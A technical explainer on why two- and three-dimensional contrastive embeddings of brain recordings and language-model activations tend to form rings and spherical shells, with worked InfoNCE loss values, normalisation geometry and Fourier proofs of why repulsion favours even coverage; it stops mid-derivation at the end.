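# Why contrastive embeddings in two or three dimensions form rings and spherical shells

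## How a contrastive encoder turns activations into a plot

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on pairs of samples. The network maps each sample to a point, and training adjusts the network so that the two samples in a chosen pair land close together and other samples land further away. Most uses of the technique produce points with dozens or hundreds of coordinates, which other programs take as input. Researchers can also ask for only two or three coordinates and plot the points. Neuroscientists do this with recordings from animals' brains, and some researchers do it with the internal activity of language models. The plotted points may form a closed ring or a hollow ball, and readers may be too quick to take such a shape as a fact about the brain or the model.

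### A path in thousands of dimensions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called the activation vector, or the activations for short. In LLaMa-7B, the larger of the two models in ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, the list has 4,096 entries, so the state of one layer at one token is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and that point moves as the model reads more tokens.

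In *Meandering on Manifolds*, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, had the model Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and stored the activations at the last token of each sentence. Each stored vector reflects the story up to the end of that sentence, and a story of twenty sentences becomes a sequence of twenty points. Goodfire fitted a curved surface to the points and found that each story's path wanders over it as the emotional tone changes.

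Other researchers cut the path more finely or more coarsely. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) takes one point for every token that the model generates: if $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ after token $t$, the trajectory is the ordered list $h_{\ell,1}, h_{\ell,2}, \dots, h_{\ell,T}$, and since the responses could run to 15,000 tokens, $T$ can be large. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, take one point per step of an argument, each computed from all the steps so far. (There is also a different kind of path, which *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) follows: the text stays the same and the point moves from one layer to the next.)

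Plotting the path requires reducing its 4,096 dimensions to two or three. The usual tools are principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the points vary most and keeps the first two or three, and UMAP, which links each point to its near neighbours and lays out the resulting network in the plane. Zhou and colleagues drew their paths with PCA. PCA and UMAP both ignore the order of the points along the path, which the researcher knows and a contrastive encoder can use.

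### The encoder and its pairs

The tool CEBRA, short for "Consistent EmBeddings of high-dimensional Recordings using Auxiliary variables", made contrastive plots common. Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2022) introduced it for neuroscience in the preprint *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*, and *Nature* published the final version under the same title (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023). In their best-known example, CEBRA made a three-dimensional plot from the firing of 48 to 120 neurons per rat while the animals ran up and down a straight track. CEBRA is still in use, and *BrainWideBench* (2026) and *NeuroLens* (2026) both include it among the methods they compare.

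The encoder is a small neural network $f$ that takes an activation vector $x$ and returns $D$ numbers, where $D$ is the output dimension the researcher sets before training. The simplest encoder in CEBRA has four layers. A second design reads ten consecutive time steps, so each point in the plot summarises a short window of activity. In the standard setting, the encoder's last operation divides the output vector by its length. This keeps only the vector's direction, so every point lies on a circle for $D = 2$ or a sphere for $D = 3$.

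The encoder starts with random weights, so the initial plot is random too. Training then repeats one step many thousands of times. Each step takes a sample $x$, called the anchor, a sample $y_+$ that should lie near it, called the positive, and several samples $y_1, \dots, y_n$ that should lie further away, called the negatives. It then adjusts the weights slightly so that the encoder's output better matches this arrangement. The negatives are usually drawn at random from the whole dataset or from the current batch (the few hundred samples used in one step). A negative drawn this way can happen to be a close neighbour of the anchor, but training still pushes it away.

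Almost all of the researcher's influence on the picture goes through the choice of positives, and there are three common rules.

The simplest rule is to choose a positive close in time to the anchor. In the story, sentence 8 would be the positive for sentence 7. The version of CEBRA that *NeuroLens* describes takes the positive from the same trial as the anchor, at a small time offset, and uses no labels. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the same rule to a language model, though not for plotting, by pairing the activations at each token with those at the previous token.

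Labels can also determine which sample is the positive. If every sample has a category, the positive is a random sample from the anchor's category, however far apart the two are in time. For a continuous label, such as a rat's position, Schneider and colleagues first collect the changes in position that occur over a set interval in the recording. They pick one of those changes at random, add it to the anchor's position and use the sample whose position is closest to the sum as the positive. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the category rule to language models in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*. They took 9,215 English words, each linked to one of 26 emotions, and described each word by thousands of features extracted from a model's activations. They then trained CEBRA with the emotion as the label and $D = 3$.

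Augmentation creates positive pairs without using time or labels. The researcher randomly alters one item twice, for instance by taking two different crops of the same photograph, and treats the two results as a positive pair. This is standard practice for images, and *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) bases its analysis of contrastive learning on it. Activation vectors have no obvious equivalent of a crop, and CEBRA does not use augmentation.

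### The loss, with one value worked by hand

To say how well a given arrangement of points fits the pairs, the training needs a measure of closeness. The usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two output vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Its denominator is the product of their lengths, so if both vectors have length 1, the cosine similarity equals their dot product.

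The loss is a single number that training tries to make small. The one that matters here is InfoNCE. For one anchor, in the form that Wang and Isola use, it is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

Here $s_+$ is the cosine similarity between the anchor's point $f(x)$ and the positive's point $f(y_+)$, $s_i$ is the same measure between the anchor's point and the $i$-th negative's, $n$ is the number of negatives, $\tau$ (tau) is a positive number called the temperature, and log is the natural logarithm. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability of picking the positive from the $n + 1$ candidates using only their similarity to the anchor. As the fraction approaches 1, $L$ approaches 0. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to lower the average of $L$ over many anchors.

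In this example, the anchor lies at 0° on a circle, the positive at 60° and two negatives at 90° and 180°, with $\tau = 0.5$.

| Point | Angle | Similarity $s$ | $s/\tau$ | $e^{s/\tau}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 60° | 0.5 | 1 | 2.718 |
| Negative A | 90° | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Negative B | 180° | −1 | −2 | 0.135 |

The three exponentials add up to 3.854. The fraction is 2.718 / 3.854 = 0.705, and the loss is −log 0.705 = 0.349.

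If only the positive moves, from 60° to 30°, its similarity rises to 0.866 and the loss falls to 0.183. If only negative A moves, from 90° to 120°, the loss falls to 0.170, so pushing a negative away helps about as much as pulling the positive in. Moving negative B can't reduce the loss because it is already directly opposite the anchor. If the encoder sent all four samples to the same point, the three exponentials would be equal and the loss would be log 3, or 1.099, which is far higher than for the arrangement in the table.

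Writing out the logarithm separates the two effects:

$$L = -\frac{s_+}{\tau} + \log\Big(e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i/\tau}\Big)$$

The first term, usually called attraction or alignment, falls as the positive moves closer to the anchor. The second, called repulsion or uniformity, falls as the negatives move away from the anchor.

CEBRA's version of the formula leaves $e^{s_+/\tau}$ out of the sum inside the logarithm, so the sum covers only the negatives. For the same four points this gives −1 + log 1.135 = −0.873 instead of 0.349. A negative loss is therefore not a sign of an error in CEBRA, and loss values from programs that use different versions are not comparable. Both versions push and pull in the same directions, with a small practical difference in the pull on the positive. In Wang and Isola's form this pull weakens as the fraction nears 1, while in CEBRA's form the slope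 with respect to $s_+$ is always $-1/\tau$.

The temperature sets how much near negatives count compared with far ones. In the example, negative A contributes $e^{1/\tau}$ times as much to the sum as negative B. That factor is 2.7 at $\tau = 1$, 7.4 at $\tau = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\tau = 0.1$. At a low temperature, almost all the repulsion on a point comes from its closest neighbours, while at a high one all the negatives repel it more or less equally. No value is standard. Wang and Isola chose 0.5, with 256 negatives per positive pair, when they trained an encoder to place small photographs on a circle. Schneider and colleagues' printed code defaults to 1.0, and their software can also learn the temperature along with the weights. *Dynamical Modeling of Behaviorally Relevant Spatiotemporal Patterns in Neural Imaging Data* (2025) tried 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 for CEBRA.

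### Pieces, loops and voids

Topology provides more precise terms for describing a plot than "looks like a ring." It is the study of the features of a shape that survive bending and stretching, but not necessarily cutting or gluing. For plots in two or three dimensions, the relevant features are separate pieces, loops and enclosed voids, which the Betti numbers count in that order.

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Voids |
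|---|---|---|---|
| Line segment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shell (surface of a ball) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus (surface of a doughnut) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A loop counts only if it cannot shrink to a point without leaving the shape. On a shell, every closed curve can shrink to a point along the surface, so the loop count is zero. On a torus, a curve around the central hole cannot shrink, and neither can a curve around the tube, so the count is two. The hollow inside the tube is the void. The segment and the disc have the same Betti numbers, although one is a line and the other an area, because dimension alone does not change them. An open arc that covers nine tenths of a circle also has the numbers of a segment, 1,0,0, even if it looks like a ring.

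Real plots consist of separate dots, so strictly speaking a thousand dots are a thousand pieces with no loops. Schneider and colleagues therefore use persistent cohomology, which surrounds every dot with a ball, grows all the balls together, and records the radius at which each loop or void appears and the radius at which it fills in. Features that last over a long range of radii count towards the Betti numbers, and brief ones are treated as noise. This also closes small gaps, so an arc whose ends nearly meet can be counted as a ring.

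A contrastive encoder places its points on a circle or a sphere. Points spread all the way around the circle have Betti numbers 1,1,0, and points spread all over the sphere have 1,0,1, whatever the points represent. So if a researcher trains such an encoder on the activations from Goodfire's stories and the plot shows a ring or a shell, the shape could come from either the activations or the method.

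## What dividing by length does in two and three dimensions

Part of the shape in such a plot comes from the encoder's last operation. Call the encoder's raw output $z = (z_1, \dots, z_D)$. Its length, or norm, is $\|z\| = \sqrt{z_1^2 + \dots + z_D^2}$, and the plotted point is $u = z/\|z\|$. Here are three raw outputs for $D = 2$:

| Raw output | Length | Plotted point | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
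| (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 53.1° |
| (6, 8) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) | 53.1° |
| (4, −3) | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) | −36.9° |

The first two outputs are 5 units apart before the division but land on the same point after it, because they differ only in length. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a smaller example, in which (1, 0) and (2, 0) both become (1, 0). Division can also move outputs near the origin farther apart. The outputs (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) start only 0.2 apart but end up on opposite sides of the circle.

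Dividing by length removes one degree of freedom. The $D$ plotted numbers must satisfy $u_1^2 + \dots + u_D^2 = 1$, so once $D - 1$ of them are known, the last is fixed except for its sign. Each point can be described by one angle when $D = 2$ and by two angles, like latitude and longitude, when $D = 3$. The three-dimensional plots that Schneider and colleagues made from rats' neurons, and that Wu and colleagues made from emotion words, therefore have only two free numbers per point.

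None of this depends on training or on the data. Even an encoder with random weights puts every point on the circle or sphere. It may put them all on one short arc, though, because the division doesn't determine how much of the circle or sphere they cover.

Dividing by length also bends straight paths and changes how fast a point appears to move. Suppose the raw output moves at constant speed along a straight line from (−10, 1) to (10, 1). The plotted point sweeps through about 169° of the circle, slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end. It covers 90° while the raw output crosses the middle tenth of the line, where it is closest to the origin.

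Appending a positive constant to each input vector before dividing by length preserves information about the original length, but adds a dimension. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that does this. With a constant of 1, (1, 0) becomes (1, 0, 1) and then (0.71, 0, 0.71), while (2, 0) becomes (2, 0, 1) and then (0.89, 0, 0.45), so the two inputs remain distinct.

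### Why the loss needs normalised outputs

The outputs are divided by their length so that their scale does not affect the loss. Without normalisation, the similarity between two outputs $u$ and $v$ would be their dot product, $\|u\|\|v\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Doubling every output would multiply every dot product by four, which has the same effect on InfoNCE as dividing the temperature by four.

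In the worked example above, the loss for the four points was 0.349 when all lengths were 1. If all four outputs double in length and keep their angles, the loss falls to 0.018. If they triple, it falls to about 0.0001. The arrangement is no better, since the positive is still 60° away. As long as each positive is closer in angle than the negatives, the encoder can keep lowering the loss just by making its outputs longer. Cosine similarity prevents this because it divides by the lengths, so changing them doesn't affect the loss.

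The effect also appears when only one side of the comparison keeps its length. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (Feng and Watanabe, 2026) studies text search, where a model compares a query with many documents. If the model normalises the document embeddings but not the query embedding, the query embedding's length multiplies the inverse temperature $1/\tau$. Queries with longer embeddings then get a sharper softmax (the step that turns similarities into probabilities) and larger training updates.

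Normalising can make a model perform worse. Feng and Watanabe trained Contriever, a search model that had already learned from large amounts of text, and tested it on BRIGHT, a set of searches that require reasoning. Its ranking score was 7.4 with cosine similarity and 12.7 when the document embeddings kept their lengths. When they started the same kind of network from random weights, however, cosine similarity gave the best score on three of the four groups of tests. The encoders that researchers use for plotting also start from random weights, but they are far smaller than a search model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

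### Why training moves points only along the surface

The loss depends only on the directions of the raw outputs, so making one slightly longer or shorter doesn't change the loss. The gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest, therefore has no component along the line from the origin to the raw output. Training pushes each raw output at right angles to that line.

The size of the push follows from two facts. Attraction lowers $-\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the anchor and its positive, and this quantity changes with the angle at rate $\sin\varphi$. Moving the raw output sideways by a small distance $\delta$ turns it by an angle of $\delta/\|z\|$. At a temperature of 1, the gradient of the attraction term therefore has size

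$$\frac{\sin\varphi}{\|z\|}$$

With the positive 30° away, the attraction term's gradient has size 0.5 for an output of length 1 and 0.1 for an output of length 5. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* that the repulsion term's gradient is also perpendicular to the output and shrinks in proportion to $1/\|z\|$. Feng and Watanabe measured how sensitive the training signal was to each part of the output. For Contriever under cosine similarity, the sensitivity was about $10^{-5}$ for direction and about $10^{-20}$, effectively zero, for length.

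A sideways step also lengthens an output. By Pythagoras, an output of length 5 that moves 1 unit sideways ends up with length $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.10. If every output could move freely, each step would lengthen it or leave it unchanged. Longer outputs turn more slowly. Draganov and colleagues showed that the maximum improvement in a pair's cosine similarity from one step falls with the square of the length, so doubling the lengths cuts it to a quarter.

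Real encoders don't follow this rule exactly. All the outputs come from one set of weights, so training can't move each output independently. Draganov and colleagues saw lengths shrink in some runs. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also shortens the outputs.

### What the discarded lengths contain

The lengths are informative even though the loss doesn't depend on them. Draganov and colleagues trained two kinds of image encoder on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and measured the lengths of the raw outputs for other images. Unseen photographs from CIFAR-10 had slightly shorter outputs than the training photographs, and photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different categories, had much shorter ones. The same pattern appeared when they trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10.

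Draganov and colleagues also classified each image by the categories of its nearest neighbours, and they were right more often for images with long outputs. The people who labelled the photographs also agreed more often about those images.

The growth effect could explain this. Common kinds of sample receive many updates in roughly the same region of the sphere, and each update tends to lengthen the outputs there. In a simulation with four classes of artificial data, Draganov and colleagues found no short outputs in the densest regions. When they made some classes more frequent than others, the frequent classes had longer outputs. They describe the space before normalisation as a "spiky ball", meaning that outputs extend further from the centre in some directions than in others.

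So two neighbouring points in a normalised plot may represent a state that appeared thousands of times in training and one that hardly appeared at all. A researcher can recover the difference by saving the encoder's output before normalisation and colouring each point by the length of that output. However, the photograph experiments used encoders with 256 or 2,048 output numbers, and the link between length and how often a state appeared may be weaker in an encoder with only two or three.

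### A sphere without the division

Outputs can gather near a sphere even when the encoder doesn't divide each one by its length. In *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, Gui, Ma and Ma (2025) trained encoders on pairs of descriptions of the same item, like a photograph and its caption. In their simplest test, each description was a list of 20 random numbers. The two lists in a pair shared two numbers, and the rest were unrelated noise. Each list had its own encoder, which returned three numbers.

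Gui and colleagues divided the dot product by the average length of each encoder's outputs, not by the lengths of the two outputs being compared. This prevents the encoders from lowering the loss by scaling up all their outputs together, but any single output can still be longer or shorter than average. In the trained encoders, almost all the outputs had lengths close to the average, so they lay near the surface of a sphere. Their estimated dimension was 2, matching the two shared numbers, even though the outputs had three coordinates.

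When outputs differ in length, a negative can have a higher similarity to the anchor than the positive does, even if the positive is better aligned with it. For example, if an anchor and its positive both have length 0.8 and point the same way, their similarity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A negative of length 1.2 in almost the same direction has a similarity to the anchor of about 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so it counts as the better match in the loss. Giving all the outputs the same length removes this problem.

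Gui and colleagues saw the lengths even out again with 20 output numbers and five shared ones. Their encoders had five layers. When they used two-layer encoders on the first test, the paired outputs failed to line up and came out perpendicular to each other, so an encoder has to be flexible enough for the argument to apply. Even so, removing the division for each point is not enough to rule out a sphere that comes from the method. (An encoder can also compare outputs by straight-line distance, and then its loss does depend on length.)

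### How a shell can look like a ring

A page or screen is flat, so a picture of a sphere loses another dimension. Assume the points cover the sphere evenly and the viewer looks straight down the third axis. Each point then appears in a disc of radius 1, at distance $r = \sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2}$ from the centre.

Archimedes found that the area of a sphere between two parallel planes depends only on the distance between the planes. The height $u_3$ of an evenly placed point is therefore equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. A point appears further than $r$ from the centre of the disc when its height is between $-\sqrt{1-r^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so the share of such points is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. For $r = 0.9$ this share is $\sqrt{0.19} \approx 0.436$, so about 44% of the points appear in the outer band, which covers only $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of the disc's area.

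Of 1,000 points, 436 fall in the outer band, compared with 190 for an evenly filled disc. Only 134 fall within half the radius, compared with 250 for the filled disc. The density at the centre is half the average for the disc. With few points or faint markers, the plot can look like a ring with some noise inside it.

Rotating the plot distinguishes a ring from a shell. A ring narrows to an ellipse as it turns and becomes a line when seen edge-on, while an evenly covered shell has the same dense rim from every angle. A single printed view isn't enough to tell them apart, but two views at right angles usually are.

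Plotting the two angles on a flat map, with longitude across and latitude up, creates a different false impression. Evenly spread points seem to gather along the equator, because half of the sphere's area lies within 30° of the equator but that band takes up only a third of the map's height.

### Plotting some of the coordinates

Researchers often train an encoder with more than three output numbers and plot only two or three of them. If the points cover the sphere in $D$ dimensions evenly and the plot shows $k$ of the coordinates, with $k$ smaller than $D$, the density at distance $r$ from the centre of the plot is proportional to

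$$(1-r^2)^{(D-k-2)/2}$$

We can derive this formula by fixing the $k$ plotted coordinates. The squares of the other $D - k$ coordinates must then add up to $1 - r^2$, so those coordinates lie on a smaller sphere of radius $\rho = \sqrt{1-r^2}$. The size of that sphere's surface is proportional to $\rho^{D-k-1}$ and measures how many hidden positions lie behind one spot in the plot. The large sphere also slopes more steeply away from the plotted directions towards the rim, which puts more surface behind each spot and adds a factor of $1/\rho$. The product of the two is $\rho^{D-k-2}$. For $D = 3$ and $k = 2$, this is $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which gives the dense rim of the flat shell.

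A simulation can check the formula by drawing $D$ independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and dividing the resulting vector by its length, which gives a point with an evenly distributed direction. *Shared Gaussianization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the reverse of this fact: multiplying an evenly distributed direction by an independent random length from a chi distribution with $D$ degrees of freedom gives an exactly normal cloud.

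The following table shows the formula's results for plots of three coordinates. The region within half the radius is 12.5% of the ball's volume, and the region beyond 0.9 of the radius is 27.1%. The last column gives the share of points that land in the outer 19% of the disc's area when the same plot is flattened onto a page. This share is $0.19^{(D-2)/2}$.

| $D$ | Points within half the radius | Points beyond 0.9 | Appearance in three dimensions | Points in the disc's outer 19% when flat |
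|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 100% | Hollow shell | 44% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 53.7% | Ball, densest at the rim | 19% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 27.1% | Evenly filled ball | 8% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 3.0% | Ball, densest at the centre | 0.7% |

For $D = 3$ there are no hidden coordinates, so every point is on the surface. For $D = 4$ the ball is densest near its surface in three dimensions, but it looks like an evenly filled disc on the page. For $D = 5$ the exponent is zero, so the density is the same everywhere in the ball.

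Suppose a researcher plots the output of an encoder with $D = 3$, then trains another on the same activations with $D = 8$ and plots its first three coordinates. The first plot shows a shell, and the second shows a cloud with a dense middle. Every embedding from the second encoder is still exactly 1 unit from the origin when all eight coordinates are included, which the researcher can confirm by summing their squares. Going from $D = 8$ to $D = 3$ makes a shell appear in the same way.

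The cloud also shrinks as $D$ rises. Each squared coordinate averages $1/D$, so the typical distance from the centre in a plot of three coordinates is $\sqrt{3/D}$, or 0.61 for $D = 8$ and 0.31 for $D = 32$. Plotting software usually hides this by rescaling the axes. For large $D$, the cloud approaches a normal distribution. *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (Betser, Gofer and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, InfoNCE training leads to Gaussian structure in high-dimensional outputs.

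The same formula, with $k = 1$, applies to a graph of one coordinate over time. If the points cover a circle evenly, about 29% of them have a first coordinate above 0.9 or below −0.9, although those values make up only a tenth of the range. The graph therefore seems to stay near its two extremes. On an evenly covered sphere with $D = 3$, the share is exactly 10%.

All these figures assume that the outputs cover the whole sphere evenly, but an encoder with many output numbers may use only part of it. When Gui and colleagues gave their encoders more than five output numbers for data with five shared variables, the estimated dimension of the outputs levelled off near five. If the outputs of an eight-number encoder all lie on one circle, a plot of three coordinates will show an ellipse, or a line if the circle is edge-on, rather than a filled ball.

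## Why repulsion spreads points over the whole circle or sphere

Normalisation puts every point on the circle or sphere, but the points could still all sit in one small region of it. The repulsion term of the loss spreads them out. With very many negatives, this term is lowest when the points cover the whole circle or sphere evenly, whatever the activations represent.

### The loss with very many negatives

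The repulsion term in InfoNCE contains a sum over the negatives, so it grows with their number $n$. Wang and Isola subtracted $\log n$ from the loss to cancel this growth and then let $n$ go to infinity. The loss becomes

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)\cdot f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x'}\, e^{f(x)\cdot f(x')/\tau}\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, taken over positive pairs $(x, y)$ in the attraction term and over independent random samples $x$ and $x'$ from the data in the repulsion term. All outputs have length 1, so the dot products are cosine similarities.

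The attraction term is lowest when both members of every positive pair land on the same point, which Wang and Isola call perfect alignment. In the repulsion term, the inner average measures how crowded an anchor's surroundings are, because nearby samples contribute most to it. The term takes the logarithm of this average for each anchor, then averages over all anchors. Wang and Isola proved that a perfectly uniform encoder, one whose outputs cover the sphere evenly, minimises the repulsion term whenever such an encoder exists.

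Positive pairs appear only in the attraction term, and the repulsion depends only on where the points lie. Choosing positives by label instead of by time therefore changes the attraction but not the repulsion.

Real training uses a finite number of negatives, $n$. Wang and Isola showed that the resulting error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from 256 negatives to 65,536, a number some image encoders use, makes the bound on the error 16 times smaller. CEBRA's formula, unlike theirs, leaves the positive out of the sum, but this difference disappears as $n$ approaches infinity. On an evenly covered circle with $\tau = 0.5$ and 256 negatives, a perfectly aligned positive already contributes only a little over 1% of the sum.

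### Photographs on a circle

Wang and Isola tested the idea on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten categories. They took a network based on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and changed it to return two numbers and divide them by their length. They compared three versions of it:

- one with its random initial weights
- one that they trained together with a linear classifier to predict each photograph's category
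- one that they trained with InfoNCE at $\tau = 0.5$ with 256 negatives, using two random alterations of the same photograph as a positive pair.

They then plotted the outputs for the 10,000 photographs in the validation set. The contrastive encoder's outputs covered the circle most evenly, and the two members of each positive pair were close together.

The contrastive encoder produced a ring because its loss made it spread its points as widely as possible, and they could only lie on a circle. The classifier's loss only requires the categories to be separable, so an encoder can do well on it and still leave gaps. Normalisation can't explain the difference, since all three encoders normalise their outputs, and there is no reason to think that photographs in ten categories form a loop.

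In another experiment, Wang and Isola trained encoders on photographs from the STL-10 dataset, using a weighted sum of two simple measures, alignment and uniformity. When they gave alignment far more weight, the encoder sent every photograph to the same point. They also continued training an already trained encoder on one measure at a time. Training on uniformity alone made the outputs more even but moved the positives further apart, and training on alignment alone did the reverse.

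### A proof for the circle

We can use a Fourier series, which writes a function of an angle as a sum of waves, to prove that repulsion favours points spread evenly around the circle. It's easiest to start with the average of $e^{s/\tau}$ over all pairs of points, where $s$ is the similarity of the two points, and deal with the logarithm afterwards.

On a circle, the similarity of two points is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them. The Fourier series is

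$$e^{\cos\theta/\tau} = I_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} I_k \cos(k\theta)$$

The coefficients $I_k$ are modified Bessel functions evaluated at $z = 1/\tau$:

$$I_k(z) = \sum_{m=0}^{\infty} \frac{(z/2)^{2m+k}}{m!\,(m+k)!}$$

Every term in this sum is positive, so every $I_k$ is positive.

Now let $c_k$ be the average of $e^{ik\theta}$ over the points. In other words, multiply each point's angle by $k$, place a new point at the resulting angle, and find the centre of the new points. The average of $\cos k(\theta - \theta')$ over two independent points is $|c_k|^2$, so the average over all pairs is

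$$A = I_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} I_k\,|c_k|^2$$

If the points cover the circle evenly, every $c_k$ in the sum is zero and $A = I_0$. Any other distribution has at least one nonzero $c_k$, and because its coefficient $I_k$ is positive, $A$ is larger. The even distribution is therefore the only one that minimizes $A$.

Each wave corresponds to a different kind of unevenness. The number $|c_1|$ is the distance between the centre of the circle and the mean of the points, so it is large when the points cluster on one side. The number $|c_2|$ is large when they cluster at two opposite places, and $|c_3|$ is large when they cluster at three equally spaced places.

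Wang and Isola prove more generally that, on the unit sphere in any number of dimensions, the uniform distribution is the only one that minimises the average of the Gaussian potential $e^{-t\|u-v\|^2}$. On the sphere, this potential equals $e^{-2t}e^{2ts}$, so with $t = 1/(2\tau)$ it is the same quantity as above, apart from a constant factor. For an ordinary sphere, spherical harmonics replace the waves, and Zhao and colleagues give a formula for their coefficients, which are again all positive.

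Zhao and colleagues proved that an uneven distribution gains no advantage from the logarithm in InfoNCE. The loss takes the logarithm for each anchor before averaging over anchors, and an average of logarithms can be lower than the logarithm of the average, which could otherwise favour an uneven distribution. But if some points in a distribution have more crowded surroundings than others, moving a small share of the points to the least crowded places lowers the repulsion term. A distribution that minimises the term must therefore have equally crowded surroundings at every point. The average of the logarithms then equals the logarithm of the average, so the argument from positive coefficients applies.

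The proof requires all the coefficients to be positive. VICReg, a training method without negatives, controls only the variances and covariances of the outputs. Zhao and colleagues point out that clusters at equal distances along the positive and negative axes satisfy VICReg perfectly. With two output numbers, there are four such clusters, at right angles, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are all zero but $c_4$ isn't. InfoNCE gives these clusters a higher loss than an even ring.

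### What each arrangement costs

We can calculate the repulsion term exactly for simple arrangements. With two equal clusters on opposite sides of the circle, half of the samples have a similarity of 1 to any anchor and the other half −1. At $\tau = 0.5$ the inner average is $(e^2 + e^{-2})/2 = 3.76$, and its logarithm is 1.33. The other values in this table come from the same kind of calculation, which gives $\log I_0(2)$ for points spread evenly over the circle and $\log(\sinh(2)/2)$ for points spread evenly over the sphere.

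| Arrangement | Repulsion term at $\tau = 0.5$ |
|---|---|
| All samples at one point | 2.00 |
| Two opposite clusters | 1.33 |
| Three equally spaced clusters on a circle | 1.00 |
| Four equally spaced clusters on a circle | 0.87 |
| Six equally spaced clusters on a circle | 0.83 |
| Even circle | 0.82 |
| Even sphere | 0.60 |

Most of the reduction in loss comes from the first few clusters. The loss for six equally spaced clusters is only 0.0014 higher than for a perfectly even circle, so at this temperature repulsion does almost nothing to spread them into a smooth ring.

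An encoder with $D = 3$ could also place its points on a ring, for example around the equator of the sphere. The similarities would be the same as on a circle, so the repulsion term would again be 0.82. Covering the whole sphere lowers it to 0.60, so in three dimensions repulsion alone favours a shell over a ring by about 0.23. One spherical harmonic, of degree 2, accounts for 94% of the difference between the ring's inner average (2.28) and the shell's (1.81). It measures whether points gather at the equator and leave the poles empty.

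Even a few clusters can have a lower repulsion term than a ring if they are spread over the sphere. The term is 0.80 for four clusters at the corners of a regular tetrahedron and 0.65 for six at the corners of an octahedron. For twelve at the corners of an icosahedron, it is within 0.002 of the value for points spread evenly over the sphere.

So if a trained encoder produces a ring on a sphere, something other than repulsion must account for it. Attraction can, if the ring lets positive pairs sit closer together than the shell would. At $\tau = 0.5$, an increase of about 0.11 in the average similarity of positive pairs is enough to offset the ring's 0.23 higher repulsion loss.

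The lowest possible value falls as the number of outputs rises. For an evenly covered sphere with $D = 8$ it is 0.24, and by Wang and Isola's formula it approaches zero as $D$ grows, because independent random directions in high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. An encoder with three outputs may reach a lower loss than one with two just because a sphere has more room than a circle, so the lower loss isn't evidence that the activations need a third dimension.

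### How temperature changes the repulsion

The coefficients $I_k$ depend on the temperature, so the temperature determines which kinds of unevenness matter. The next table gives the first three coefficients on the circle as fractions of $I_0$. Repulsion is highest when all the points coincide and lowest when they are spread evenly around the circle, and the last column shows what share of that drop two opposite clusters achieve.

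| $\tau$ | $I_1/I_0$ | $I_2/I_0$ | $I_3/I_0$ | Share achieved by two opposite clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 34% |

At a very high temperature, only the first wave has significant weight. The exponential $e^{s/\tau}$ is then almost the straight line $1 + s/\tau$, so repulsion depends only on the average similarity, which equals the squared distance of the mean from the centre. Wang and Liu (2020) derived the same limit in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*. In this limit, all arrangements with their mean at the centre are equally good, including two opposite clusters, a square, an even ring and an even shell. At the default temperature of 1 in Schneider and colleagues' printed code, two opposite clusters already achieve about three quarters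 of the possible reduction.

At low temperatures, finer unevenness costs almost as much as coarse unevenness. Zhao and colleagues worked out the cost of a small departure from even coverage. If the density on the circle is proportional to $1 + \varepsilon\cos(k\theta)$ and $r = I_k/I_0$, their result gives an increase in the repulsion term of about

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, r\left(1 - \frac{r}{2}\right)$$

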